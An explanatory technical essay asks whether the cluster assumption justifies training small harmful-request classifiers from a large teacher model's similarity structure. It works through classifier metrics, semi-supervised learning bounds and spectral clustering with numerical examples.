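# Does the cluster assumption justify training harmful-request classifiers from a teacher's similarity structure?

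## Harmful-request classifiers, scarce labels and the argument to be tested

A harmful-request classifier is a model that decides whether a request to an AI system breaks a written policy on which requests count as harmful. AI companies run these classifiers alongside their chatbots and agents, and they are usually smaller and cheaper than the models they guard. The traditional way to build one is to collect requests, have people label each as allowed or forbidden, which is the expensive part, and train a model on the labeled requests.

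The cluster assumption, an old idea in machine learning, is that inputs in the same group mostly share a label. If it holds for requests to AI systems, a developer could train a classifier with fewer labels by having a large model sort unlabelled requests into groups by similarity, training a small model to reproduce the groups, and using a handful of labels to name them. Whether this works depends on whether similar requests get the same verdict under a safety policy.

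### Where the classifier sits and what it computes

Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, describe harmful-request classifiers as checks that run on the user's request before the main model answers, or on the answer afterwards. Systems respond to flagged content in different ways. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes smaller models that screen requests to Claude Fable 5, a large model, for dangerous biology. If one of them flags a request, the system sends it to Opus 5, which is less able to help somebody build a weapon. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes using a small, fast classifier to pick out content in domains such as biology and self-harm, and then a slower model to check that content against a detailed policy.

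A harmful-request classifier aims to identify malicious requests, whether or not they lead to harmful responses. Of the 6,000 prompts in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 53% are labeled malicious, but only 509 drew a harmful response from any of seven models.

Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, present a classifier whose mechanics are easy to follow. It has 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and takes an instruction, a yes/no question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the content to check. It computes one raw score for the answer "yes", z_yes, and one for "no", z_no, and turns the pair into a number between 0 and 1:

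s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

With z_yes = 2 and z_no = 0, s is 0.88, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so this content counts as a violation. A lower threshold would catch more harmful requests but also block more innocent ones.

### Counting the mistakes

A table of counts shows missed harmful requests and false alarms separately. Suppose 10,000 requests arrive, 100 of them harmful (an invented figure), and the classifier flags 78% of the harmful requests and 1% of the rest. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reported these rates for a method in which Claude Fable 5 rates the safety of its own conversations.

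| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 78 | 22 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, here 78 of 100. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 78 of 177, or 44%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 56%. It falls towards zero if either precision or recall does.

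All four depend on who decided what was harmful. Zhang and colleagues used a stronger classifier's flags as their reference, so their 78% measures agreement with that classifier, not with human judgement.

F1 also depends on the proportion of harmful requests in the test set. If half of the 10,000 requests were harmful and the two rates stayed the same, F1 would rise from 56% to 87%. Test sets can contain a much larger share of harmful requests than ordinary traffic does. Anthropic tested a classifier for nuclear-weapons queries on synthetic prompts and reported 94.8% recall, no false positives and 96.2% accuracy. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning. On live conversations, the same classifier did produce false positives, some of them in discussions of events in the Middle East.

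Recall, precision and F1 each describe a classifier at one threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) covers every threshold. It is the area under a plot of recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold goes from strict to lenient, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful request scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. Unlike F1, the AUC does not depend on the proportion of harmful requests. This makes it more stable across test sets, but it also means that a classifier with a high AUC can still produce many false alarms when harmful requests are rare.

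Small classifiers can do well by these measures, so size does not seem to be the main obstacle. Zaratiana and colleagues built one with 0.3 billion parameters that reaches an average F1 of 87.7% on five benchmarks of requests. The best of the larger models they compared has 7 billion parameters and reaches 89.4%.

### Why safety labels are scarce

OpenAI trains its traditional classifiers on thousands of hand-picked examples of safe and unsafe content, which it describes as slow and costly to gather. A newer kind of model avoids much of this work by reading the policy itself and reasoning about whether a request breaks it. But OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform such a model, and that the reasoning is too slow and expensive to run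 on everything. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of OpenAI's total compute. Small trained classifiers are therefore still useful, and they still need labels.

In some domains, very few people are qualified to supply labels. For its nuclear classifier, Anthropic relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration. The agency's staff spent a year probing Claude models in a secure environment, then compiled a list of risk indicators at a classification level that let them share it. Anthropic generated hundreds of test prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked the scores against the expected labels.

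Hiring more labellers does not settle what the labels should be. In an audit for *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, two people judged the same 1,050 pairs of request and response. They agreed on 92.57% of them, but one person marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other marked 103. These figures imply that both marked 93 pairs and only one of them marked a further 78, so they agreed on little more than half of the pairs that either called harmful. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, partly reflects this. Chance alone would produce 77.87% agreement here, so kappa is (92.57 − 77.87) / (100 − 77.87) = 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement.

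Borderline requests are even harder to label. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained a set of classifiers on one part of a public dataset and used them to select prompts from the rest with a predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Kappa between their annotators on these prompts was 0.55, and the new labels matched the dataset's original ones on only 72% of them. Language models also disagree when they replace human annotators. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), every pair of model annotators gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of samples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, even when both models came from the same family.

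Labels also go out of date when policies change. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 50,000 social-media posts, 10,000 of which took a different label after one policy change. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes relabelling old data after such a change as often impractical.

Calling labels "scarce" needs a qualification, since Calvi and colleagues trained their classifier on about 54.1 million samples. Most came from public datasets, each with its own definitions of harm. Many such datasets contain wrong labels, so the team discarded samples where a language model disagreed with the label. They then tested on harm categories that the public data had not covered. A model trained only on the public data was right in 90.8% of its flags but caught just 46.0% of the violations, for an F1 of 61.1%. Adding artificial examples, which another language model had written to separate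 neighbouring categories, raised recall to 95.0% and F1 to 84.4%, while precision dropped to 75.9%. Labels made under some policy are therefore plentiful, but there are too few made under the policy in force for the requests that are hard to classify under it. Unlabelled requests are easy to collect because they arrive in daily traffic.

### Similarity, teachers and students

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Unlabelled requests can help only if their arrangement, meaning which ones lie close together and where the gaps fall, is informative about the labels.

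To speak of closeness at all, one needs to turn text into numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model computes for a text, such that texts the model treats alike get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how far two vectors u and v agree in direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top line multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the products, and the bottom line divides out their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) the result is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3) it is 0, and for vectors in opposite directions it is −1. Real texts with much the same meaning can score well below 1. When different people each wrote one sentence about what a prompt's author wanted, Ferrao and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.62 between their sentences.

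Distillation trains one model, the student, to copy some aspect of another, the teacher. In *Training Machine Learning Models More Efficiently with Dataset Distillation*, Nguyen and Lee (2021) say the best-known form passes on a large teacher's predictions. For harmful requests, this is response distillation, in which the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output for each input, such as its probability of harm. In relational distillation, the student learns to reproduce the similarities the teacher assigns to pairs of inputs.

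Suppose request A asks how to break into a neighbour's flat, B asks the same thing in other words, and C asks for a bread recipe. Under response distillation, the teacher might supply harm probabilities of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.01. Under relational distillation, it might supply a similarity of 0.9 for A and B, and 0.1 for each of them with C, and training would adjust the student's embeddings until their similarities matched. A thousand requests yield a thousand responses but 499,500 pairs, so the relational signal is much larger. But the similarities do not show which requests are forbidden. The same numbers would fit a policy that banned bread recipes and allowed burglary. The relational method is appealing because the teacher need never have seen the policy, but for the same reason the method still needs some labels.

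### The argument in four steps

The case for training a harmful-request classifier in this way, with very few labels, runs as follows.

1. The teacher's similarities form groups. Requests have to fall into clumps, with strong similarities inside each clump and weak ones between them, or the student has no groups to copy. Measurements of embeddings, and of the activations inside language models, bear on this. So does the procedure for cutting a network of similarities into groups, because the analyst chooses some of its settings, including how many groups to look for.

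2. The groups match the policy's categories. This is where the cluster assumption enters, and it is a claim about the policy as much as about the teacher. A general-purpose teacher may well group requests by topic, while a policy can draw its line through the middle of one: Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires scientists to grow the very pathogen they want to prevent. Lu and colleagues warn that broad resemblance in meaning can miss the subtle distinctions near a policy's boundary. The relevant evidence is where harmful and harmless requests on the same subject lie in embeddings, and what happens to the match when a company revises its policy while the requests stay as they were.

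3. The student learns the groups. A theorem supports this step. It links relational distillation to spectral clustering, a standard way of splitting a network of similarities into groups, and it bounds the share of inputs that end up in the wrong group. That share runs over all requests, harmful and harmless together, so its meaning for a small harmful class takes some separate arithmetic. Experiments that distil actual safety models supply the practical side. A student can also copy its teacher faithfully and inherit a grouping by topic, so success here is no evidence that the groups fit the policy.

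4. A few labels name the groups. If every group were pure, one label each would be enough, and twenty groups would cost twenty labels. Mixed groups are another matter. In a group of 1,000 requests with 30 harmful ones among them, the correct majority label is "harmless", and it lets all 30 through however many labels went into establishing it. Proofs about the cluster assumption give the number of labels needed in the favourable case. For real requests the evidence comes from experiments that combine few labels with many unlabelled examples, and from moderation systems that already spread labels from one item to its neighbours.

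## What the cluster assumption proves about the number of labels

A proof supports the last step of the argument, in which a few labeled examples determine the labels of whole groups. The proof requires an exact definition of a group, which the early statements of the cluster assumption did not give.

Seeger (2000) stated the cluster assumption that two inputs should share a label if they are connected by a path that runs only through regions where inputs are relatively common. Chapelle and colleagues (2010) give a looser smoothness assumption, that inputs close together are likely to share an output. Mey and Loog (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, describe the cluster assumption as one way to define "close", in which two inputs are close if they lie in the same cluster. A related version, low-density separation, is the assumption that the boundary between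 labels should run where inputs are sparse.

In *Generalization Error Bounds in Semi-supervised Classification Under the Cluster Assumption*, Rigollet (2007) found two obstacles to proving anything from Seeger's wording. Labels can be random, so two copies of one input may get different labels, and "relatively common" has no definition. To handle random labels, Rigollet defines η(x) as the probability that input x gets label 1. The best label for x is 1 if η(x) is at least 1/2, and 0 otherwise. To define "relatively common", Rigollet chooses a level λ and keeps only the inputs where the density p(x) is at least λ. The clusters are the separate regions that remain. Regions closer together than a chosen distance count as one cluster, and clusters may not be arbitrarily thin. Rigollet's cluster assumption is that the best label is the same everywhere in a cluster.

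The cluster assumption can hold in a cluster with mixed labels only if the best label is the same for every input. Suppose 20% of the labels in a cluster are "harmful". If every input has the same 20% chance of that label, perhaps because annotators disagree about the same text, the best label is "harmless" throughout and the assumption holds. If the policy forbids one identifiable fifth of the cluster and allows the rest, the best label changes inside the cluster and the assumption fails. So when a policy gives every text one definite verdict, the assumption requires all texts in a cluster to get the same verdict.

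### Known clusters and the exponential rate

Suppose the clusters are known and we have n labels for inputs drawn at random. Rigollet's classifier takes a majority vote in each cluster. For a cluster whose best label is 1, the proof is as follows.

1. Score each labelled input +1 if it lies in the cluster and has label 1, −1 if it lies in the cluster and has label 0, and 0 if it lies elsewhere. The vote can go wrong only if the average score is zero or less.
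2. The expected score is δ, the cluster's share of all inputs multiplied by the average lead of the best label over the other. A cluster that holds half of all inputs and splits 80 to 20 has δ = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.
3. A wrong vote therefore requires the average to fall at least δ below its expectation. Hoeffding's inequality, which Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi (2019), in *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning*, state in its general form, limits the chance of this to exp(−nδ²/2).
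4. A wrong vote adds δ to the error rate.

Adding up the clusters, each with its own δ_j, gives Rigollet's theorem:

excess error ≤ 2 Σ_j δ_j exp(−n δ_j² / 2)

Excess error is the error beyond what the best possible classifier would make. The factor of 2 comes from the two-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality.

If a single cluster contains every input and has a 20% minority, δ is 0.6. One label gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. Five labels give the wrong answer if three or more come from the minority, and the probability of that is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 5.8%. With fifteen labels, a wrong answer requires at least eight from the minority.

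| Labels | Chance that the vote is wrong | Hoeffding's limit on that chance | Expected share of inputs misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 84% | 32% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 41% | 23.5% |
| 15 | 0.42% | 6.7% | 20.3% |

Hoeffding's limit is loose, but it correctly shrinks exponentially, here falling tenfold with every 13 further labels. Without cluster structure, error rates typically fall as 1/√n, so a tenfold cut takes a hundred times as many labels. The last column cannot drop below 20%, because the vote gives the whole cluster one label. The theorem leaves this 20% out of the excess error because it assumes no classifier could avoid it. That is true if the 20% is random disagreement, but not if it consists of forbidden requests that a better classifier could pick out.

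With many clusters, the number of labels needed depends on how the developer collects them. If twenty equal clusters each have a 20% minority, each δ_j is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. Rigollet's formula then guarantees an excess error below 1% only after about 10,600 random labels, because it depends on the square of δ_j, which is small for small clusters. A Chernoff bound, which is tighter when most labels miss any given cluster, lowers this to about 410. A developer who can see the clusters and choose which inputs to label needs 11 per cluster, or 220 in all. The promise of very few labels therefore holds best when there are a few large clusters, or when the developer spreads labels deliberately across the clusters.

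### Estimated clusters and the inputs outside them

In practice the clusters are unknown and must be estimated from the unlabelled inputs. Rigollet's procedure uses m of these inputs to estimate where the density exceeds λ, trims away thin parts, splits what remains into connected pieces, and takes a majority vote of the labels in each piece. The excess error inside the clusters is then at most the sum of two terms. One shrinks as a power of m, and the other is exp(−n(θδ)²/2), where δ is now the smallest positive δ_j and θ is any number between 0 and 1. Setting θ near 1 almost restores the rate for known clusters but makes the first term larger. If there are enough unlabelled inputs to make that term negligible, the labels are about as effective as if the clusters were known.

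Rigollet defines clusters by density, whereas spectral clustering uses the similarities between pairs of points. Rigollet's theory can still apply, since it extends to any definition of clusters that a learner can estimate reliably from data.

A more serious restriction is that the assumption covers only inputs inside clusters. Rigollet proved that, if any labelling may go with any distribution of inputs, unlabelled data cannot improve the rate at which the error outside the clusters falls. The exponential rate applies only to the error inside them. If 10% of requests fall outside, the error on those requests shrinks at the ordinary slow rate and soon makes up most of the excess error. Rigollet suggests leaving such inputs to a classifier trained on labels alone, or declining to classify them when there are too few labels. A kind of attack that few people have tried yet may well fall outside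 the clusters, where the theorem does not show that unlabelled data helps a harmful-request classifier.

Lowering λ brings more inputs inside the clusters, but it also makes the assumption harder to satisfy, because the clusters grow and merge while the best label must still be constant on each. Rigollet leaves users to choose λ according to how much they trust the assumption. Choosing λ from the data would require labels, and with few labels the guarantee would become much worse.

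### The gap between clusters and the cost of dimension

Singh, Nowak and Zhu ask in *Unlabeled data* how much unlabelled data it takes to tell clusters apart. They compare the margin, roughly the width of the gap between clusters, with the typical spacing between data points. For n points scattered through a cube of side 1 in d dimensions, the spacing is about n^(−1/d), ignoring constants and logarithms.

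In two dimensions, 100 labelled points have a spacing of about 0.1, and 10,000 unlabelled points have a spacing of about 0.01. If the gap between clusters is 0.3 wide, the labelled points are enough to detect it and the unlabelled ones add nothing. If it is 0.03 wide, the labelled points are too sparse to detect it but the unlabelled ones are dense enough, so semi-supervised learning outperforms supervised learning. If it is 0.003 wide, both sets are too sparse. Clusters can also overlap, and the density then jumps at the edges of the overlap. Unlabelled data also helps in this case, provided the overlap is wide compared with the spacing of the unlabelled points.

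This explains why earlier theorems seemed to conflict. With a fixed gap, a learner that keeps collecting labels can eventually identify the clusters from the labelled examples alone, so unlabelled data does not change the long-run rate. It helps only when labels are limited, as they are for a developer with a few dozen expert verdicts.

Dimension is a more serious problem. In ten dimensions, 10,000 points have a spacing of about 0.4, and resolving a gap of 0.03 would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ points. To guarantee that a learner does about as well as one that knows the clusters, Singh and colleagues require roughly (n/ε)^d unlabelled points, where n is the number of labels, d is the dimension, and ε is the error of the learner that knows the clusters. For 100 labels and an error of 1%, that is 100 million points in two dimensions and 10⁴⁰ in ten. Because ε can fall exponentially as n grows, fully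 matching an exponential rate takes exponentially many unlabelled points. Fewer points may be enough in practice, but text embeddings commonly have hundreds of dimensions, so the guarantee is of no practical use for raw embeddings.

Epstein and Meir (2019), in *Generalization Bounds For Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Learning With Autoencoders*, point out that the bound improves if inputs are first mapped to far fewer dimensions and the gaps between clusters do not narrow too much. They show that an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, can do this under suitable conditions. A teacher that places requests in a few well-separated groups would do the same. Their theorem does not cover such teachers, so whether a given teacher does this has to be measured.

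### What happens without a link between inputs and labels

All of these gains require the distribution of inputs to be informative about their labels. Seeger also gave a simple account of what happens when it isn't, which Mey and Loog summarise. Suppose the parameters that determine how inputs are distributed are chosen independently of those that determine how inputs get their labels. We can then learn about the first set of parameters from unlabelled inputs, but those inputs don't change our beliefs about the second.

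Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, showed how little a learner can gain from unlabeled data in this situation. They gave the semi-supervised learner perfect knowledge of the input distribution, which is more than it could have in practice, and assumed only that the labels follow a simple form of rule. In their basic case, every input is a number and the label changes at an unknown threshold. To reach an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence, about 300 labels are enough for a learner that ignores the distribution, and about 185 for one that knows it. As the requirements get stricter, the saving approaches a factor of two, and they proved that no semi-supervised method can do appreciably better.

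The proof relies on the fact that stretching the number line in the right places makes any smooth distribution uniform, however clumped it was, while a threshold rule remains a threshold rule. Clumps and gaps therefore make no difference to the number of labels needed when the threshold could be anywhere. Ben-David and colleagues conjectured more generally that, for any set of candidate rules, knowing the distribution reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor.

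Ben-David and colleagues also argue that, even under Rigollet's assumption, k clusters in d dimensions reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most about d. This doesn't contradict Rigollet's exponential rate, because the two results consider different worst cases. Ben-David and colleagues allow labels that are barely better than coin flips, for which Rigollet's δ is close to zero and the exponential rate is not useful. They also compare against a learner that divides the space into k simple cells, which works only if such cells can separate the clusters. Even a factor of d is not small for embeddings with hundreds of dimensions.

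Later lower bounds also show limits on how much unlabelled data can help. Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz (2016), in *Minimax Lower Bounds for Realizable Transductive Classification*, considered a learner that sees the inputs it will be tested on, like a moderation team with a fixed backlog to sort. In the worst case, it needs as many labels, up to a constant factor, as a learner that ignores the backlog. Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019), in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, proved that if no amount of labelled data is enough to learn a problem, adding unlabelled data does not make it learnable, as long as the number of labels determines the size of the unlabelled set. Otherwise, a learner with enough labelled data could discard some of the labels, treat those inputs as unlabelled, and so learn the problem from labelled data alone.

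### When the link is wrong

A learner that relies on a false link between how inputs are distributed and how they are labelled can do worse than one that ignores unlabelled data. Ben-David and colleagues studied the rule that puts the boundary where inputs are sparsest, using examples in which each label corresponds to one bell curve, a very favourable case.

In one example, the two curves have standard deviation 1 and centres at 0 and 2. Their sum has a single peak at 1, which is also where the best boundary lies, so a rule that avoids dense regions will miss it. Rigollet's formal assumption excludes this case, because the best label changes in the middle of a single dense region. In another example, the curves have different widths and centres at 0 and 4. Cutting at the sparsest point between them gives an error of 0.21, against 0.17 for the best cut. (These figures appear to add the two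 classes' error rates, so the share of all inputs misclassified is about half of each.) The error is about a quarter higher than the best achievable, and more unlabelled data does not reduce this gap, because it only locates the sparsest point more precisely. In a third example, cutting at the sparsest point doubles the error.

Grouping requests by topic would be the same kind of mistake when the policy counts only some requests on a topic as harmful. A few labels would not expose the mistake if most of them happened to agree with the majority in their group.

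### The replies

*Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, 2013) showed that the conjecture of Ben-David and colleagues is partly right. If the learner chooses from a finite set of rules, knowing the distribution reduces the number of labels needed by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the set's size. A similar limit applies to infinite sets with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. (Both results allow the supervised learner twice the error.) But the paper also describes sets of rules for which a semi-supervised learner succeeds with a fixed number of labels and a supervised learner may need arbitrarily many.

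Their construction does not use the cluster assumption. Inputs are strings of zeros and ones, and each candidate rule outputs the digit at one position. If most positions are almost always 0 in the unlabelled strings, the rules for those positions are nearly identical, and the learner can replace them all with the single rule "always answer 0". This leaves only a few distinct rules, and a few labels are enough to choose between them. A supervised learner sees too few strings to know which positions it can ignore.

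Golovnev and colleagues proved that, for strings of n digits, knowing the distribution can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor that grows as log n, which matches the upper limit. They also proved that this advantage disappears when the learner must allow for every possible labelling, because the labels it has seen then give no information about unlabelled inputs.

These replies show that unlabelled data can help even without a link between inputs and labels, by showing which rules in a restricted set are interchangeable. This helps little with harmful requests, because nobody has a short list of simple rules that is sure to include the policy, so a developer who wants one label to cover a thousand requests still needs the link.

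Göpfert and colleagues give an example with only two possible inputs, where the best label for the more common input is always 1. Unlabelled data can then solve the whole problem without any labels. But if the two inputs may be almost equally common while their labels stay far from random, no fixed budget of unlabelled data improves the worst-case rate, because it can't reliably show which input is more common. Göpfert and colleagues call their examples artificial and leave open whether such conditions arise naturally.

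### One distribution and one labelling

None of the theorems gives a reason to expect a link between the distribution of inputs and their labels in any particular task. Mey and Loog describe a relevant causal argument by Schölkopf and colleagues (2012), who argue that unlabelled inputs can help when the label causes the input, as an illness causes symptoms, but not when the input causes the label. Harmful requests fit both patterns. A malicious purpose shapes what somebody writes, which favours the cluster assumption. But the label comes from applying a policy to the finished text, and the people who wrote the policy did not consult the distribution of requests when they decided what counts as harmful.

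The cluster assumption is an empirical premise about one distribution of requests and one way of labelling them. If it holds for a company's traffic under one policy, it can still fail when the policy changes, even if the clusters stay the same. It can also fail when users begin to ask for different things. A failure caused by a policy change cannot be detected from unlabelled data, because the data looks the same under both policies.

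Testing the cluster assumption takes more labels than naming the clusters does. Labeling fifteen random examples from a cluster will almost certainly identify its majority class when the minority is 20%. But if all fifteen labels agree, a developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a minority larger than 18%. Ruling out a minority larger than 1% with the same confidence would take 299 labels from that cluster, all in agreement.

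## How a similarity graph is turned into categories

The densities that define Rigollet's clusters are impractical to estimate for text embeddings, but a teacher's similarities offer another way to define groups. These similarities form a similarity graph, in which each node is a request and each edge is weighted by how similar its two requests are. Cutting the graph where its edges are weak divides the requests into groups.

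### Weights, degrees and cuts

The standard method is spectral clustering, which *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) derives step by step. Let w_ij be the weight between requests i and j, and let W be the matrix of these weights. The degree d_i of a request is the sum of its weights. The volume of a group, vol(A), is the sum of its members' degrees. If A is one group and B is all the other requests, cut(A, B) is the total weight of the edges between them.

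Looking for the smallest cut usually gives a useless answer. Suppose six requests form two tight trios, with a weight of 1 between members of the same trio. Two edges of weight 0.3 join the trios, and a seventh, odd request has a single edge of weight 0.2 to the first trio. Cutting off the odd request costs 0.2 and separating the trios costs 0.6, so the smallest cut isolates one request and leaves the real groups together. The normalised cut avoids this by dividing by volume:

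Ncut(A, B) = cut(A, B) / vol(A) + cut(A, B) / vol(B)

Isolating the odd request now gives a normalized cut of 0.2/0.2 + 0.2/13.4 = 1.01, nearly all of it from the first term, which divides by the request's own small volume. Separating the trios gives 0.6/7.0 + 0.6/6.6 = 0.18.

The normalised cut can also be described using a random walk that moves from request to request, choosing each step with probability proportional to the edge weight. The normalised cut equals the long-run chance that a step from A leaves A plus the long-run chance that a step from B leaves B, so it is low when the walk seldom crosses between them.

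### Why eigenvectors approximate the cheapest cut

Nobody knows an efficient way to find the cheapest normalised cut of a large graph, but eigenvectors give an approximation. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. The relevant matrix is the normalised weight matrix S, with entries

S_ij = w_ij / √(d_i d_j)

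The normalised Laplacian is I − S, where I is the identity matrix. It has the same eigenvectors as S, and each of its eigenvalues is 1 minus the corresponding eigenvalue of S. The "smallest" eigenvectors of the Laplacian (those with the smallest eigenvalues) are therefore the "leading" eigenvectors of S (those with the largest eigenvalues).

1. Describe a split by giving each request a number f_i. If the two groups have equal volume, use +1 for A and −1 for B. (Unequal volumes need √(vol(B)/vol(A)) and −√(vol(A)/vol(B)).)
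2. Add up w_ij (f_i − f_j)² over all pairs, and divide by the sum of d_i f_i². Pairs within a group contribute nothing, so only the edges in the cut count, and the result is exactly Ncut(A, B).
3. Now allow the f_i to be any numbers, not just two values. Require only that the sum of d_i f_i is zero, which rules out giving every request the same number.
4. The best f then comes from the second leading eigenvector of S, after dividing each entry by √d_i. If λ₂ is its eigenvalue, the minimum is 1 − λ₂. The first eigenvector, with eigenvalue 1, corresponds to giving every request the same number, so it contains no information about groups.
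5. Turn the numbers back into groups, for instance by their sign. For k groups, take the k leading eigenvectors, so that each request has k coordinates, and gather the requests around k centres with the standard k-means algorithm.

Because step 3 only adds options, every split into two groups has a normalised cut of at least 1 − λ₂. If the graph consists of k pieces with no edges between them, the eigenvalue 1 occurs k times and the k leading eigenvectors identify the pieces exactly.

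When the pieces are not fully separate, the result can be worse than the best cut. Von Luxburg's tutorial describes ladder-shaped graphs, due to Guattery and Miller, on which an unnormalised version of the method cuts k edges even though a balanced cut through only two edges exists. Von Luxburg concludes that there is no guarantee on the quality of the approximation, but *Lecture Notes on Spectral Graph Methods* (2016) warns that some of the tutorial's claims about such guarantees are wrong. Cheeger's inequality does provide a guarantee for normalised cuts. If some group with at most half the total volume has 1% of its volume in edges that leave it, the best threshold on the second eigenvector finds a group for which this share is at most 20%. This guarantee is weak, but it does not get worse as the graph grows.

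The analyst also has to choose the number of groups and the edges. The graph can keep every edge, with weights that fall with distance, or it can join each request only to its nearest neighbours, or join all pairs closer than some threshold. In a tutorial example with 200 points drawn from four bell curves, von Luxburg joined each point to its ten nearest neighbours, and the graph split into four separate pieces. When she kept every edge, the graph was a single piece and the clusters appeared only in the later eigenvectors. Spectral clustering found the four groups on both graphs, but she knew of no theory on how the choice of graph affects the result in general.

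### A worked example with topic and intent

Even the cut that removes the least total similarity may not separate harmful requests from harmless ones. An invented collection has four groups of equal size: harmless requests about locks, harmful requests about locks, harmless requests about medicines, and harmful requests about medicines. The harmful requests include how to enter a neighbour's flat and how to drug somebody secretly. The similarity of two requests is 1, plus 0.5 if they share a topic and 0.2 if they share an intent.

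| | Locks, harmful | Locks, harmless | Medicines, harmful | Medicines, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locks, harmful | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Locks, harmless | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Medicines, harmful | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Medicines, harmless | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Every row adds up to 5.4, so normalising the matrix means dividing it by 5.4. The entries of its four eigenvectors are all +1 or −1. Each eigenvalue is the dot product of the original matrix's first row with the corresponding eigenvector, divided by 5.4.

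| Pattern | Values for the four groups | Sum for the first row | Eigenvalue | Normalised cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5.4 | 1 | none |
| Topic | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1.0 | 0.185 | 0.815 |
| Intent | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.4 | 0.074 | 0.926 |
| Topic and intent crossed | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These eigenvalues are the same whether each group has one request or a thousand. (Larger groups only add further eigenvalues of 0.)

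The second eigenvector separates requests by topic, so two clusters recover topic perfectly and miss intent. Half the requests in each cluster are harmful, so any labelling of the two clusters gets half of all requests wrong. The topic cut reaches the minimum of 1 − λ₂, so the error does not come from the approximation. More unlabelled requests would not help either. The similarities contain information about intent, but it is in the third eigenvector, which a two-cluster method discards.

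Four clusters recover all four groups, because the topic and intent coordinates together separate them. Each cluster then contains only one group, but naming the clusters takes at least four labels, even though the policy has only two verdicts.

Here too, the split depends on which edges are kept. Keeping only the edges above 1.6 splits the graph into the four pure groups, and keeping those above 1.4 splits it into the two topics. No threshold splits it into one harmful piece and one harmless piece.

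Topic comes first because it adds more to the similarity than intent does. If the two bonuses were swapped, two clusters would recover intent and two labels would be enough. The number of topics also matters. With T equally common topics, the topic sum stays at 2 × 0.5 = 1, while the intent sum is 0.2 × T, so intent becomes the second eigenvector when there are more than five topics. This happens only if harmful requests resemble each other across unrelated topics, so that a burglar's question is more similar to a poisoner's than to a pharmacist's. If shared intent adds to the similarity only within a topic, topic always comes first, and twenty topics need forty clusters and at least forty labels. The similarities of real requests determine which case is closer to the truth.

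### Spreading labels along the edges

Spectral clustering forms the groups first and names them afterwards, while label propagation uses the labels from the start. *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions* (Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, 2003) fixes the scores of labelled items at 1 or 0 and gives every unlabelled item the weighted average of its neighbours' scores. An item's score then equals the chance that a random walk from it reaches an item labelled 1 before one labelled 0.

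Suppose four requests form a chain. The first is labeled 1, the last is labeled 0, and the middle two are unlabeled. With equal weights, the middle scores are 0.67 and 0.33. If the middle edge has a weight of 0.1 and the other two have a weight of 1, the scores become 0.92 and 0.08. Most of the change in score now happens at the weak edge, as the cluster assumption requires.

Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues, in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*, published a variant that lets labels spread without fixing the scores of labelled items. It starts from a table Y of the known labels and repeatedly updates a table of scores F:

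F ← c S F + (1 − c) Y

Each update takes a share c of each score from the neighbours and the rest from the original labels Y, where c is between 0 and 1 (0.99 in the experiments). The scores settle at (1 − c)(I − cS)⁻¹ Y, which amplifies the leading eigenvectors of S more than the others.

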